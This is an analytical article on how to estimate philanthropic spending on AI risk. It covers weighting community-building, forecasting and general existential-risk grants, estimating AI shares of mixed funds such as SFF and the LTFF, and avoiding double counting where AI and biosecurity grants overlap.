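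Some of the AI grants outside the AI label exceed $1 million. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* includes $6.65 million for AI field-building at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and about $1.69 million for an AI safety fellowship at PIBBSS, both from April 2025. Together with ERA's grant, these total about $10.7 million that a search by AI label would miss.

A narrow total already includes some field-building, because some field-building grants are labeled as AI grants. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI received $441,613 in February 2025 for "AI Governance Field-building", and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists the grant under the AI heading.

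### A 2022 calculation and its correction

A member of the capacity-building team once proposed a weight for community-building grants in an online discussion of global AI safety spending. They added Open Philanthropy's public 2022 grants tagged as AI safety to those tagged as longtermist community-building, which gave about $155 million. They thought it reasonable to count between 50% and 100% of the community-building money, chose 75% without claiming a particular basis, and arrived at about $115 million.

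That result does not follow from the method. Three-quarters of the whole $155 million is $116 million, so the calculation seems to have discounted the AI-labelled grants as well, which should count in full. With L for the AI-labelled grants and w for the weight on community-building, both in the sense of the general weighting formula, the total in millions of dollars should be:

**Total = L + w × (155 − L)**

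At a weight of 75%, this comes to $116 million plus a quarter of L. The published $115 million would be right only if Open Philanthropy had given almost nothing under its AI label that year.

The team member's comment gave only a combined sum for the two categories, so L has to come from elsewhere. Earlier in the same discussion, another participant looked through Open Philanthropy's website and put its AI grants for 2022 at roughly $65 million. That leaves $90 million for community-building. The total is then $65 million if community-building has a weight of zero, $110 million at 50%, about $133 million at 75%, and $155 million at 100%.

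The $65 million figure is also uncertain, because the items the participant listed add up to $78 million: $15 million for academics, $13 million for something at MIT, $10 million each for Redwood Research and Constellation, $5 million for the Center for AI Safety and about $25 million in other grants. The items also include Constellation and MATS, which Bergal now counts among her team's biggest grantees, so part of the money may be community-building spending.

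Statements by Open Philanthropy staff give some idea of how far off the estimate could be. In *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) estimated that the funder had recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022. The AI label also covered governance, so L was probably higher. Zabel reported early in 2022 that her team had already committed more than $65 million that year. If all of this money appears in the 2022 grant data, L was at most about $90 million.

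| Weight on community-building | Total if L is $25 million | Total if L is $65 million | Total if L is $90 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25 million | $65 million | $90 million |
| 50% | $90 million | $110 million | $123 million |
| 75% | $123 million | $133 million | $139 million |
| 100% | $155 million | $155 million | $155 million |

These figures are calculated from rough inputs. The upper limit for L is the less certain of the two, because Zabel cautioned that key details of the 2022 grants were not yet settled. Some of the money was also for other organisations to regrant, so it could be counted in a different year or counted twice.

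The table still shows where better data would help. At a weight of 75%, the total stays between $123 million and $139 million whatever L was, so an exact split from the grant database would barely change an inclusive total, though it would change the narrow total a great deal. On the middle estimate, changing only the weight can move the total from $65 million to $155 million, so most of the disagreement about 2022 spending is about how to count community-building.

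### Should community-building count?

People who want to count these grants can point first to the funder's reasons. If staff paid for student groups and conferences mainly because they expected some of the students to work on AI risk, the money is part of what the funder spent on AI risk, much as training oncologists is part of what a hospital spends on cancer.

One objection to counting these grants is that the recipients also serve other causes. Someone who attends an EA conference may decide to work on malaria, for example. Coefficient Giving's budget partly addresses this, because EA work focused on global health and wellbeing is funded separately, through Effective Giving and Careers. A capacity-building grant to an EA organisation is therefore roughly what the funder was willing to pay for the benefits to catastrophic-risk work. However, this division doesn't separate AI from biosecurity,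 and it makes no difference under the content rule, because a conference's malaria sessions are about malaria whichever fund pays for them.

Many of the field's workers also came through community programmes. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations. Asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the EA Global and EAGx conferences (12%). MATS, then called SERI MATS and still very new, reached 2%. A compiler who counted only programmes explicitly about AI would give little weight to the influences that people named most often.

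Bergal gives the example of Ryan, who helped run an EA group at the University of Queensland while he studied for a physics doctorate. His interest in catastrophe moved from climate change to nuclear winter and then to AI, and he now co-leads MATS. At the time, there would have been little reason to count the student group's budget as AI spending. But Bergal chose her examples from people whose work she considers highly impactful, so they show that some students take this route, but not how many.

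Bergal also argues that money spent on recruiting can achieve more than money spent on research, because a person who persuades an equally talented friend to enter the field may nearly double their own lifetime contribution. When she joined in 2021 and split her time between the two kinds of grantmaking, she judged capacity building several times more impactful than technical grantmaking, though she thinks the technical opportunities have improved a lot since. She may be right, but a spending total measures only the amount spent, so her argument is not a reason to count these grants, although it is sometimes mistaken for one. Zabel similarly said of her own figures that the amount spent was a poor guide to impact, because she thought the best tenth of the team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth.

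But people who go through these programmes may not work on AI risk afterwards. Some go into biosecurity, some leave the field altogether, and others join AI companies. In another of Bergal's accounts, Gabe directed Harvard's student AI safety team and then went to OpenAI. Whether a job like that reduces catastrophic risk depends on the role, and people who worry about AI disagree about how much good anyone can do from inside the companies. A compiler who counts the training in full is treating it as spending on AI risk whichever of these paths people take.

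This objection is weaker than it looks, because spending totals don't usually depend on results. A cancer trial that fails is still cancer research, and an AI safety course was still an attempt to reduce AI risk even if none of its students go on to work in the field. What participants do afterwards affects the weight only when a programme serves several causes and the compiler has to divide its spending between them.

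For recent years, leaving out the whole category is hard to defend under either rule, because the person describing the team's work calls it mostly AI and its grants include millions of dollars for AI fellowships. For 2022 and earlier, counting all of it is about as hard to defend, at least by content. The team member's range of 50% to 100% is a reasonable estimate of motive for 2022, but the figure by content could well be lower, since the team was still describing dedicated AI safety outreach as something to expand.

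### Evidence that could set the weight

The funder's write-ups are the best place to start when weighting grants by motive. The entries for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the University of Chicago both contain a sentence linking the grant to the call on transformative AI. A compiler can give every grant with that sentence full weight and cite the text as justification. Other entries, including ERA's, mention only the focus area, and grants made before the call opened need other evidence. For a general EA grant from 2021, the funder's estimate from memory is better than an outsider's guess.

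Weighting grants by their content requires reading them. The five grants in the table of recipients total about $3.52 million. The two that are wholly about AI, to ERA and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, account for 76% of that. The share rises to 87% if the two mixed grants are counted at half their value, and to 97% if they are counted in full. Counting grants instead of dollars would change the 76% to 40%, or two grants out of five. Five hand-picked grants can't represent a whole programme, but the same procedure works on a full year's list.

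It also need not take long, because a few large grants account for much of the money. Kairos (2026), an organisation that runs AI safety training and supports university groups, announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. Someone compiling a total who starts with the largest grants will cover most of the dollars well before the end of the list, and can apply an average to the rest.

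Kairos also shows why the largest grants are worth reading closely. It describes the money as support for AI safety field-building, and its stated mission is to help society navigate transformative AI. But it has taken over the Global Challenges Project, whose workshops also cover biosecurity, and it plans more workshops for people interested in biosecurity. If the biosecurity work took only 5% of the grant, it would cost $2.5 million, more than the whole 2025 grant to ERA.

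Participants' later jobs are the most tempting evidence for dividing a programme's cost, and the easiest to misuse. A compiler needs a list of everyone who took part and a record of where they went. Bergal's survey instead started with people already in or close to the field and asked what had brought them there. If 60% of the people in a field came through certain programmes, the share of those programmes' participants who entered the field could be 5% or 80%.

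Kairos did start with its participants. It went through its past programme data, used an AI agent to search for people now in full-time AI safety jobs, and checked each case by hand. It found around 80 people at organisations it considers core to AI safety or policy, and calls this a conservative count. The result can't be turned into a rate because Kairos does not say how many participants the 80 came from. It expects to accept well over 500 people into its largest programme alone in the current round.

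Even with a full list, the compiler has to choose a denominator. Suppose 100 people attend a workshop on AI and biosecurity, and later 30 work on AI risk, 10 work on biosecurity and 60 do neither. The workshop's AI weight should be closer to 75%, the AI share of the 40 who entered either field, than to 30%. Dividing by all 100 attendees would leave 60% of the cost assigned to neither field.

Job data also arrives late, and the delay varies by person. Kairos believes that its most promising participants now start doing useful work within about five to nine months, compared with one to three years when it began. A follow-up survey after a year would catch them but miss people like Marius, another of Bergal's examples. He was a new student in 2015 when someone handed him *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. He began AI safety research on the side in 2022 and later founded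 the AI safety organisation Apollo.

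## Counting forecasting, general existential-risk research and mixed funds

Forecasting and general existential-risk research involve less money than field-building. Counting Coefficient Giving's whole forecasting fund would have added about 5% to its AI figure for 2025. The choice of what to count matters more for smaller funders that support several causes from one fund. Whoever compiles the total has to estimate the share that went to AI, and two reasonable estimates can differ by a fifth of the fund's total spending.

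### Forecasting at Coefficient Giving

Quantitative forecasters put a probability on a future event and later check it against what happened. Open Philanthropy started funding this work in 2015, and its AI governance team originally handled the grants. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced forecasting as a separate focus area in February 2024. Tereick led the two-person team, and his colleague had come from the AI governance team.

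The separate programme lasted about two years. In February 2026 the funder announced that it was winding the fund down, and it says the fund was no longer active from 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. Someone who counts grants by fund label could therefore leave a forecasting grant out of the AI total for 2025 and include an identical one in 2026.

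Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* page, which dates from before the funder was renamed Coefficient Giving, reports 31 grants totaling more than $44 million. A participant in an online discussion later counted $15.9 million in grants from the fund in 2025. Some of that money may already be in the $44 million, so the total by the end of 2025 was probably between $44 million and $60 million. Coefficient Giving has not published a final count on the closed fund's page.

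The fund's last call for proposals would have added $8–10 million. After the decision to close, Coefficient Giving told applicants it expected to support fewer projects than planned.

### Forecasting grants under other labels

Open Philanthropy gave Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, $610,000 to improve how well large language models forecast and to apply the technology to AI governance. It filed the grant under forecasting. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) $100,000 for a benchmark that measures how well language models forecast, but filed that grant under risks from advanced AI because it came through a call for projects that test AI agents on real-world tasks.

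Both grants paid for work on how well language models forecast. Only Mantic's grant had a stated link to AI governance, but a search for grants labelled as AI would find only FRI's.

A grant's label can also change after it is awarded. A larger pair of FRI grants, worth $6.3 million over three years, was meant to advance the science of forecasting, improve public policy and reduce existential risk. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* tags them as forecasting, but the grant text places them within work on global catastrophic risks. The text predates the separate forecasting programme, so Open Philanthropy probably moved the grants into that category later.

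Coefficient Giving presented the biggest relevant grant, its $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, as AI work rather than forecasting, although other people use Epoch's data to project when AI systems will reach particular abilities. The grant is more than double what Epoch received from the funder over the previous four years. It will pay for more benchmarking and data work and for new programmes on the economics of AI.

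Epoch's three-year renewal averages about $22.7 million a year, well above the $15.9 million the forecasting fund gave away in 2025. If a compiler excludes forecasting and counts Epoch as forecasting, removing Epoch would lower the total by more than leaving out the entire fund. Defining forecasting therefore matters more than deciding what to do with the fund, and the definition has to apply to grants under every label.

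People who follow these grants closely disagree about how much money goes to forecasting because they have not agreed on what counts. In one online exchange, a participant guessed that about $10 million a year of longtermist and AI money goes to forecasting. To reach even that figure, he had to include METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Another participant put the figure closer to $25 million because other funds also make forecasting grants. The lower guess looks too low for 2025, when the forecasting fund alone granted $15.9 million.

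### How much forecasting is about AI?

The forecasting programme was meant to cover more than AI. Tereick wrote that his team was interested in projects across both of Open Philanthropy's portfolios, global health and wellbeing and catastrophic risks, but that it belonged administratively to the catastrophic-risk portfolio and had historically had closer links to it. The programme page also particularly emphasised forecasts about existential and global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI and biotechnology.

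The grants are more general than this emphasis suggests. Open Philanthropy also lists $2.75 million for Metaculus, a platform where people predict world events, $550,000 for Sage, which makes forecasting software, and $200,000 for the Swift Centre, mainly for workshops for British policymakers. Together with Mantic's grant and the $6.3 million for FRI, these grants total about $10.4 million.

Only Mantic's grant, 6% of the money, has a stated purpose that concerns AI risk. If the compiler also counts FRI's grants because their description mentions existential risk, the share rises to 66%. Both figures are crude, since Mantic's grant was only partly for AI governance and FRI's grants were also meant to improve public policy. FRI received about three-fifths of the money, so the weight for these five recipients depends mostly on how the compiler reads the description of FRI's grants.

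*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post by a successful forecaster, argues that nearly $100 million of funding connected to effective altruism has produced few tangible benefits. In the comments, one reader suggested that FRI's kind of forecasting might be best thought of as a branch of AI safety. FRI's chief executive broadly agreed that it made sense to consider the work alongside other AI grants. He wrote that most of FRI's funding had gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting research, and proposed "AI measurement" as a funding category next to governance and technical safety.

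He knows FRI's budget better than any outsider, but he gave no percentage, and "the bulk" covers both forecasting about AI and forecasting with AI. The first includes expert panels that estimate when AI will transform the economy, and the content rule should count such work only as far as it bears on catastrophe. The rule should usually leave out the second, since an AI system that predicts elections, for example, has no special connection to AI risk.

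The fund's last call for proposals, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, asked for AI tools that make forecasts more accurate or help people reason soundly. Every project would have involved AI, so a keyword search would count the whole $8–10 million as spending on AI risk. But Coefficient Giving expected only a minority of the projects to focus directly on global catastrophic risks, and some of those could have been about pandemics or nuclear war.

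The motive rule gives a higher figure for the same call. Coefficient Giving was mainly interested in high-stakes decisions, especially about catastrophic risks. It also wrote that the tools could make AI models more transparent, better calibrated and more truthful, which it considers central to reducing catastrophic risk. This is fairly strong evidence that concern about AI was one reason it funded the part of the call about sound reasoning.

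The critical post suggests instead that forecasting keeps receiving money largely because effective altruists enjoy it and have made it part of their culture. If that is true of a particular grant, concern about AI was not the main reason for it, and its weight by motive should be low. The post's main complaint, that forecasting has not led to better decisions, does not affect the weight, because a spending total does not depend on results.

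For most purposes, grants for forecasts about dangerous AI should count in full, wherever the funder files them. General forecasting platforms need a partial weight, which can reasonably be based on the share of their questions or paid tournaments that concern AI risk. The compiler can leave out general software such as Sage's unless the grant text links it to AI. Counting the whole fund at 100% instead of zero raises Coefficient Giving's AI figure for 2025 from $351 million to about $367 million.

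### Research on existential risk in general

This area includes both groups that study catastrophes as a class and macrostrategy groups, which study what large developments will shape humanity's long-term future and what to do about them. Either kind of group may spend all its time on AI or almost none, and it is rarely possible to tell how much from the group's name.

Forethought is a macrostrategy group that works almost entirely on AI. Its leader describes its work as research on how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI. Under the content rule it should have a high weight, though a strict compiler would check how much of the research is about catastrophe, since research on the transition can also cover questions such as how to share the gains.

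The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $103,000 for Forethought and $60,000 for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. These sums probably understate what donors give to such groups. Coefficient Giving has endorsed Forethought to other donors, but Forethought's leader says the group does not fit Good Ventures' current preferences. Gifts from those other donors may not appear in any public list.

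The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which received $30,000 in the same round, is at the other extreme. It studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter, so its weight by content should be close to zero, even though the money comes from a fund that mostly supports AI safety.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, falls in between. The list is more helpful here because it separates the $28,000 the fund recommended for the organisation's AI Strategy Team from the $166,000 it recommended for the Worldview Investigation Team. A compiler can count the first grant in full and look up the second team's recent projects to decide how much of that grant to count. A grant to the whole organisation would have needed a single weight for all its work. Similarly, a grant to a university is easier to classify when it goes to a named AI programme than when it goes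 to the centre that hosts the programme.

Nearly all the grants on the fund's list are for "general support", so the stated purpose doesn't show how the recipient will divide the money. Staff time is probably the best substitute. If four of a centre's ten researchers work on AI risk, the compiler can use a weight of 40% and split rent and administration in the same proportion. Lists of publications are easier to get but less reliable, because a short commentary and a three-year study each count as one item and the newest work has not appeared yet.

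Any measure the compiler uses should cover a recent period, because Forethought's leader has said that the organization's research focus may change and that it wants fairly unrestricted support.

The sums are often small. An analysis of SFF's 2025 round puts grants for catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity at between $30,000 and $292,000, less than 1% of the round.

### Estimating the AI share of a mixed fund

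SFF and the LTFF do not publish an AI share, so compilers have to work one out from the grants. For 2024, McAleese counts $13.2 million of SFF's $19.86 million and $4 million of the LTFF's $5.4 million as AI safety spending. Counting all of both funds' spending would raise their combined figure by 47%, from $17.2 million to about $25.3 million. The extra $8.1 million is only about 5% of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reported under its AI heading for the same year.

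The AI share also depends on which grant rounds are counted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page reports a separate 2024 round of $4.1 million for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms built into AI chips to check or limit how people use the chips. Adding this round, which is entirely for AI, to McAleese's figures raises the AI share of SFF's 2024 giving from 66% to 72%.

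| Fund and year | Total ($ million) | AI ($ million) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF 2024, main round only | 19.9 | 13.2 | 66% |
| SFF 2024, including the chip round | 24.0 | 17.3 | 72% |
| SFF 2025 | 34.2 | 29.4 | 86% |
| LTFF 2023 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 64% |
| LTFF 2024 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 74% |

The 2025 figure comes from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which looked at the websites of all 89 recommended organisations and assigned each to one or two causes. Its minimum, $28.2 million, counts only organisations that it classed with high confidence as working mainly or only on AI. Its maximum, $30.6 million, adds the full grant of every organisation that had AI as one of its two causes. Its best guess is the average of the two.

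This method is sensible, and the range is narrow because few organisations were hard to place. However, the range does not account for misclassification, since an organisation in the wrong category would be miscounted in both the minimum and the maximum. The average also assumes that organisations with two causes spend half their grant on AI, which nobody checked. The author expects corrections to change any category by a few percentage points at most.

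He also thinks that AI's share of SFF's giving has grown, partly because many earlier recipients have switched to AI. This is plausible, but different people produced the table's 66% and 86% using different methods, which may account for some of the rise. A rougher spreadsheet for 2024, whose compiler calls its topic labels guesses, shows how much the method can matter. Grants marked simply as AI make up 62% of the money it lists. Adding five recipients with mixed or doubtful marks, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, brings the share to 72%. If every grant with a blank or a question mark also counted as AI, the share would be 83%, slightly above the minimum for 2025.

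The share of LTFF grants going to AI safety has risen, so a single percentage should not be applied to the fund's whole history. McAleese estimated that about half of the first $20 million was for AI safety, compared with roughly two-thirds in 2023 and three-quarters in 2024. The fund gave away just under $35 million in total. Applying the 2024 share to all of it gives about $26 million for AI, while counting half of the first $20 million and 74% of the rest gives about $21 million.

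There is no comparable figure for the LTFF's last two years. In *Closing the LTFF*, its managers say only that the fund had become mostly focused on AI risk, so 74% is a reasonable starting point but may be too low. Its replacement should be easier to count, because *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the new fund will regularly publish reports that break down its grants by cause, including those too sensitive to list individually.

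### Testing a share on a sample

A compiler who doubts a published share can test it without reading every grant. SFF's 2025 list is a good example because its ten largest recommendations add up to about $13 million, or 38% of the $34.33 million round.

Seven of the ten are clearly for AI work, including $2.04 million for the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, and $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SecureDNA, which received $1.5 million, screens orders for synthetic DNA and belongs under biosecurity. The other two are less clear because Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a discussion site that covers AI and many other topics, and RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center works on more than AI.

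The AI share of the top ten is 70% if only the seven are counted and 88% if Lightcone and RAND are added. The midpoint, 79%, is lower than the 86% for the full round, mainly because SecureDNA received more than half of the biosecurity money. A random sample of ten organisations would probably miss SecureDNA and overestimate the AI share, while a sample of only the largest grants gives it too much weight.

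The compiler can avoid both problems by reading all the large grants and a random sample of the rest. The estimate of AI spending is the AI money in the large grants plus the remaining money multiplied by the sample's AI share. With $10.3 million of AI money in the top ten and $21.4 million in the remaining grants, a sample share of 85% would give an overall AI share of 83%, and a sample share of 95% would give 89%. Those results are close to the ends of the published range, so the 86% figure looks about right unless the sample gives a result well outside that range.

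Checking a mixed fund's total spending can matter more than refining the estimate of AI's share. About $9.7 million of SFF's 2025 recommendations are matching pledges, which the fund pays only if the recipients raise money from other donors. If a third of that money were never paid, spending would fall by $3.2 million, more than the $2.5 million difference between the lowest and highest estimates for AI.

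A share based on motive is harder to test. Twelve people evaluated applications for the 2025 round and estimated how valuable additional money would be for each applicant. Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. A grant may therefore combine several people's reasons. The published list shows how much each group of evaluators recommended, but not why, and only Tallinn's general priorities are public.

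### SFF's share in 2026

Applying the 86% to 2026 would probably overstate the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) AI spending as counted by content. SFF expects to distribute $20–40 million in 2026 and has added rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* puts these three rounds together at $6–12 million and the main round at $14–28 million. If the main round has the same AI share as in 2025 and none of the money in the new rounds counts as AI spending, AI's share of the total falls to 60%.

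Some grants in the new rounds could still be about AI, since the fund is particularly interested in projects that connect AI with climate change or animal welfare. But it accepts applications across both fields, so a compiler should wait for the lists of recipients before giving these rounds any weight by content.

The motive rule is most likely to change the result for the self-enhancement round. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026), who is helping to evaluate applications for the main round, describes the risk of human extinction from AI as Tallinn's first priority. The fund justifies the self-enhancement round by arguing that enhanced humans might keep pace with AI instead of being replaced by it. A grant for research on human intelligence could therefore get a weight of zero when judged by content but a high weight when judged by motive.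 If the whole self-enhancement round counted, and the three new rounds were equal in size, AI's share for 2026 would be about 70%.

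## Counting work where AI and biosecurity overlap

A funder may pay for an air filter because it expects AI to help someone engineer a pandemic, even though the filter itself has nothing to do with AI. As with SFF's self-enhancement round, the weight a grant gets depends on whether it is judged by content or by motive. More money is involved here, since Coefficient Giving alone gave $65 million to biosecurity in 2025.

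Other biosecurity grants are plainly about AI, such as those for testing whether a chatbot can help a novice with dangerous laboratory work. Giving the whole category one weight will overcount spending on the air filters or undercount spending on the tests, so it makes sense to divide the work first.

### Four kinds of work

Tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons are the easiest to classify. SecureBio, which works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the AI Safety Fund supported the test. The Forum is also funding a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, in which novices attempt a multi-step biological procedure, one group with help from an AI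 model and the other with only the internet. Catastrophic AI risk includes misuse, so this work counts in full by content. It nearly always counts in full by motive too, because few funders would pay to test models for a danger they didn't think existed.

Safeguards on biological AI tools and their data count for the same reason. They include checks on who may use a model's riskier functions and software that detects dangerous requests. Researchers can also study whether dangerous abilities depend on particular biological datasets. If they do, restricting those datasets would be a safeguard.

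OpenAI has funded the Nuclear Threat Initiative to work on sharing information across borders about AI-related biological threats. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*, OpenAI committed a total of $1 million to 14 organisations, and each could also receive up to $1 million in credits for its models. The credits could therefore have a face value of up to 14 times the cash. A compiler should list them separately, since they probably cost OpenAI less than their face value and the recipients can't pay salaries with them.

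A third kind of work uses AI to defend against pandemics. OpenAI, for example, offers selected developers sponsored access to its GPT-Rosalind model for tasks such as epidemiological modelling and early detection (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Because AI is only the tool here, a model that predicts how influenza will spread gets a weight of zero by content, however advanced it is. The weight should be higher if the threat itself comes from AI, for example if the developers are trying to detect pathogens designed with an AI model.

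General defences work against almost any pathogen. They include protective equipment, clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA check what customers order. Screening can stop a person whether their instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook. An AI total that classifies spending by content should give this work little or no weight, while one that classifies by motive should weight it according to why each funder paid for it.

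| Work | Label | Weight by content | Weight by motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for help with biological weapons | AI or biosecurity | 100% | Usually 100% |
| Safeguards on biological AI tools and data | AI or biosecurity | 100% | Usually 100% |
| AI used for pandemic defence | AI or biosecurity | 0%, or more if the threat comes from AI | Depends on the funder |
| General defences | Usually biosecurity | 0% or low | Depends on the funder |

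### Where funders draw the line

The AI Safety Fund's *AISF Biosecurity RFP* sets a fairly narrow rule, limiting the call to "evaluating and improving the safe deployment of AI in biological contexts". That would cover model tests and safeguards but not masks. The EA Funds team behind the Transformative AI Fund also includes only biosecurity work that intersects with AI, at least for now.

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team accepts all four kinds. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) suggests projects as different as an air-freshener gel that disinfects a room and a test of whether AI models can help experts work on new dangerous pathogens. The request puts DNA screening and software that detects misuse of AI models under the same heading, so even the funder's subcategories don't separate general defences from AI safeguards. When the call opened, the team expected to direct more than $100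 million in 2026, but it gave no figure for the AI part. Like the capacity-building team, it may pass proposals to another team.

The OpenAI Foundation has the broadest rule. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, who leads the programme, defines AI resilience as "the ecosystem approach required to mitigate the risks of AI". Biology is one of the programme's first four areas. He includes in it making dangerous materials harder to obtain, finding outbreaks early, and strengthening protective equipment, air cleaning and medical countermeasures.

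Zaremba presents the biology work as a way to prevent engineered pandemics, but the OpenAI Foundation also says it wants society to prepare for "both naturally occurring and AI enabled outbreaks". A total that counts the whole programme as AI spending may therefore include preparation for natural pandemics. Zaremba reports that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across the four areas but doesn't say how much was for biology, so anyone compiling a figure for catastrophic AI risk has to wait for details of the individual grants.

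The Foundation's larger $25 billion pledge is even less suitable, because it also covers life sciences and curing disease. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes plans for Alzheimer's research and public health datasets, which the Foundation runs as a separate programme from AI resilience.

Work that spans AI and biosecurity may also have no cause label. Longview reports that donors gave its Emerging Challenges Fund $1.5 million in 2025 and that the fund made six grants that year. Some of the money went to groups that evaluate what AI systems can do, including whether they could speed up biological misuse. A compiler would need a description of each grant to work out how much went to this overlap.

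### One organisation under two labels

In March 2025, Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $37,000 to measure how a group of experts performs on the Virology Capabilities Test. Earlier comparisons used virologists working alone, and a model that beats one virologist may not beat a team. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* lists the grant under risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* gives the same label to an $18,550 grant for a public record of how models score on biology tests. A similar proposal sent to the biosecurity team's 2026 call could have been categorized as biosecurity.

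Open Philanthropy treated SecureBio's detection work as biosecurity. It gave $570,000 for an early-warning project (*SecureBio Pathogen Early Warning Project*) and $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which sequences genetic material to look for new pathogens.

The OpenAI Foundation has since given SecureBio $17.2 million for detection. SecureBio plans to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, and to collect nasal swabs in three more cities. Early detection is part of what Zaremba calls bio-resilience, so the grant presumably belongs to the AI resilience programme.

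| Funder | What the grant pays for | Amount | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Expert scores on a virology test for AI | $37,000 | AI risk |
| Open Philanthropy | Dashboard of AI scores on biology tests | $18,550 | AI risk |
| Open Philanthropy | Pathogen early-warning project | $570,000 | Biosecurity |
| Open Philanthropy | Nucleic Acid Observatory | $3,430,000 | Biosecurity |
| OpenAI Foundation | Faster and wider pathogen detection | $17,200,000 | AI resilience |

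Someone who sorts grants by label would count the $17.2 million but leave out the $4 million that Open Philanthropy gave for the same kind of work. Judged by content, all three detection grants should get a similar, low weight. SecureBio expects most of the gain in speed to come from better sample transport, automated lab work and faster data processing, none of which is specific to AI risk.

Judged by the funder's motive, the Foundation's grant has a much stronger claim to count as AI risk spending than Open Philanthropy's $570,000 grant. The Foundation's grant grew out of talks that began in May 2025, when an OpenAI employee was thinking about how to prepare for models that could help attackers create pandemics. Open Philanthropy's description of its grant mentions pandemics and disease outbreaks but not AI. SecureBio now gives AI as one reason for detection, but the motive rule concerns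 the funder's reasons, and a recipient naturally describes its work in terms that suit its current funder.

SecureBio also received $4 million in general support over three years, which Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* lists under biosecurity. SecureBio has a detection team and a separate team that evaluates AI models, and general support can normally pay for either. If the AI team used a tenth of the money, its share would be $400,000, about seven times the total of the two AI-labelled grants. The OpenAI Foundation's grant is easier to classify in this respect because SecureBio may spend it only on detection.

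### Counting the same grant twice

Some grants are labeled as both AI risk and biosecurity. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, about $5.12 million in general support. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* lists both AI risk and biosecurity as focus areas but doesn't give an amount for each.

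Open Philanthropy's table of biosecurity grants shows only the biosecurity label for this $5.12 million grant, while Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* shows only the AI label. Someone who takes biosecurity grants from Open Philanthropy's table and AI grants from Good Ventures would count the grant twice without seeing that it had two labels.

Open Philanthropy's table shows $2.32 million to Global Shield as AI spending, but Open Philanthropy's *Global Shield Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* lists it under both AI and biosecurity. That description covers two grants, while Good Ventures describes a single grant of $2.17 million, probably the larger of the two. A compiler who removes duplicates by matching amounts would miss this one and count both entries, recording $4.49 million. It is safer to match entries by recipient and purpose, then check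 the amounts by hand.

Double counting happens when two cause totals each include the same grant in full and someone adds the totals together. The two grants with both labels are worth $7.44 million, but they would add $14.88 million to the combined figure. Three methods avoid this:

| Method | AI ($ million) | Biosecurity ($ million) | Overlap ($ million) | Sum ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
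| Count in full under both causes | 7.44 | 7.44 | – | 14.88 |
| Assign to AI | 7.44 | 0 | – | 7.44 |
| Split equally | 3.72 | 3.72 | – | 7.44 |
| Report the overlap on its own line | 0 | 0 | 7.44 | 7.44 |

Assigning each grant to one cause is quick and works well when one purpose clearly dominates. For a think tank that works on both AI and biosecurity, it overstates spending on one and understates spending on the other. Nothing in either grant description supports a 50% split, although it looks fairer. A grant is worth splitting if the recipient can supply a budget or staff numbers for each programme.

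When someone publishes totals for both AI and biosecurity, it is usually best to report the overlap on a separate line. Readers can add that line to either figure to get everything related to that field, or add all three lines to get combined spending without counting anything twice. The overlap line should include only grants that belong in both totals, which excludes general biosecurity spending on things like masks and air filters.

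If the compiler publishes only an AI total, the model tests can count in full, because there is no second total to conflict with it. But a reader who later adds that figure to someone else's biosecurity total may count the tests twice. If the compiler states the overlap in a note under the AI total, the reader can subtract it.

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio are jointly funding the laboratory study. If each reports only its own contribution, one under AI and the other under biosecurity, the sum will be correct. The total will be too large only if a compiler credits the full cost of the study to both funders. The Forum's announcement doesn't include the amount of either contribution.

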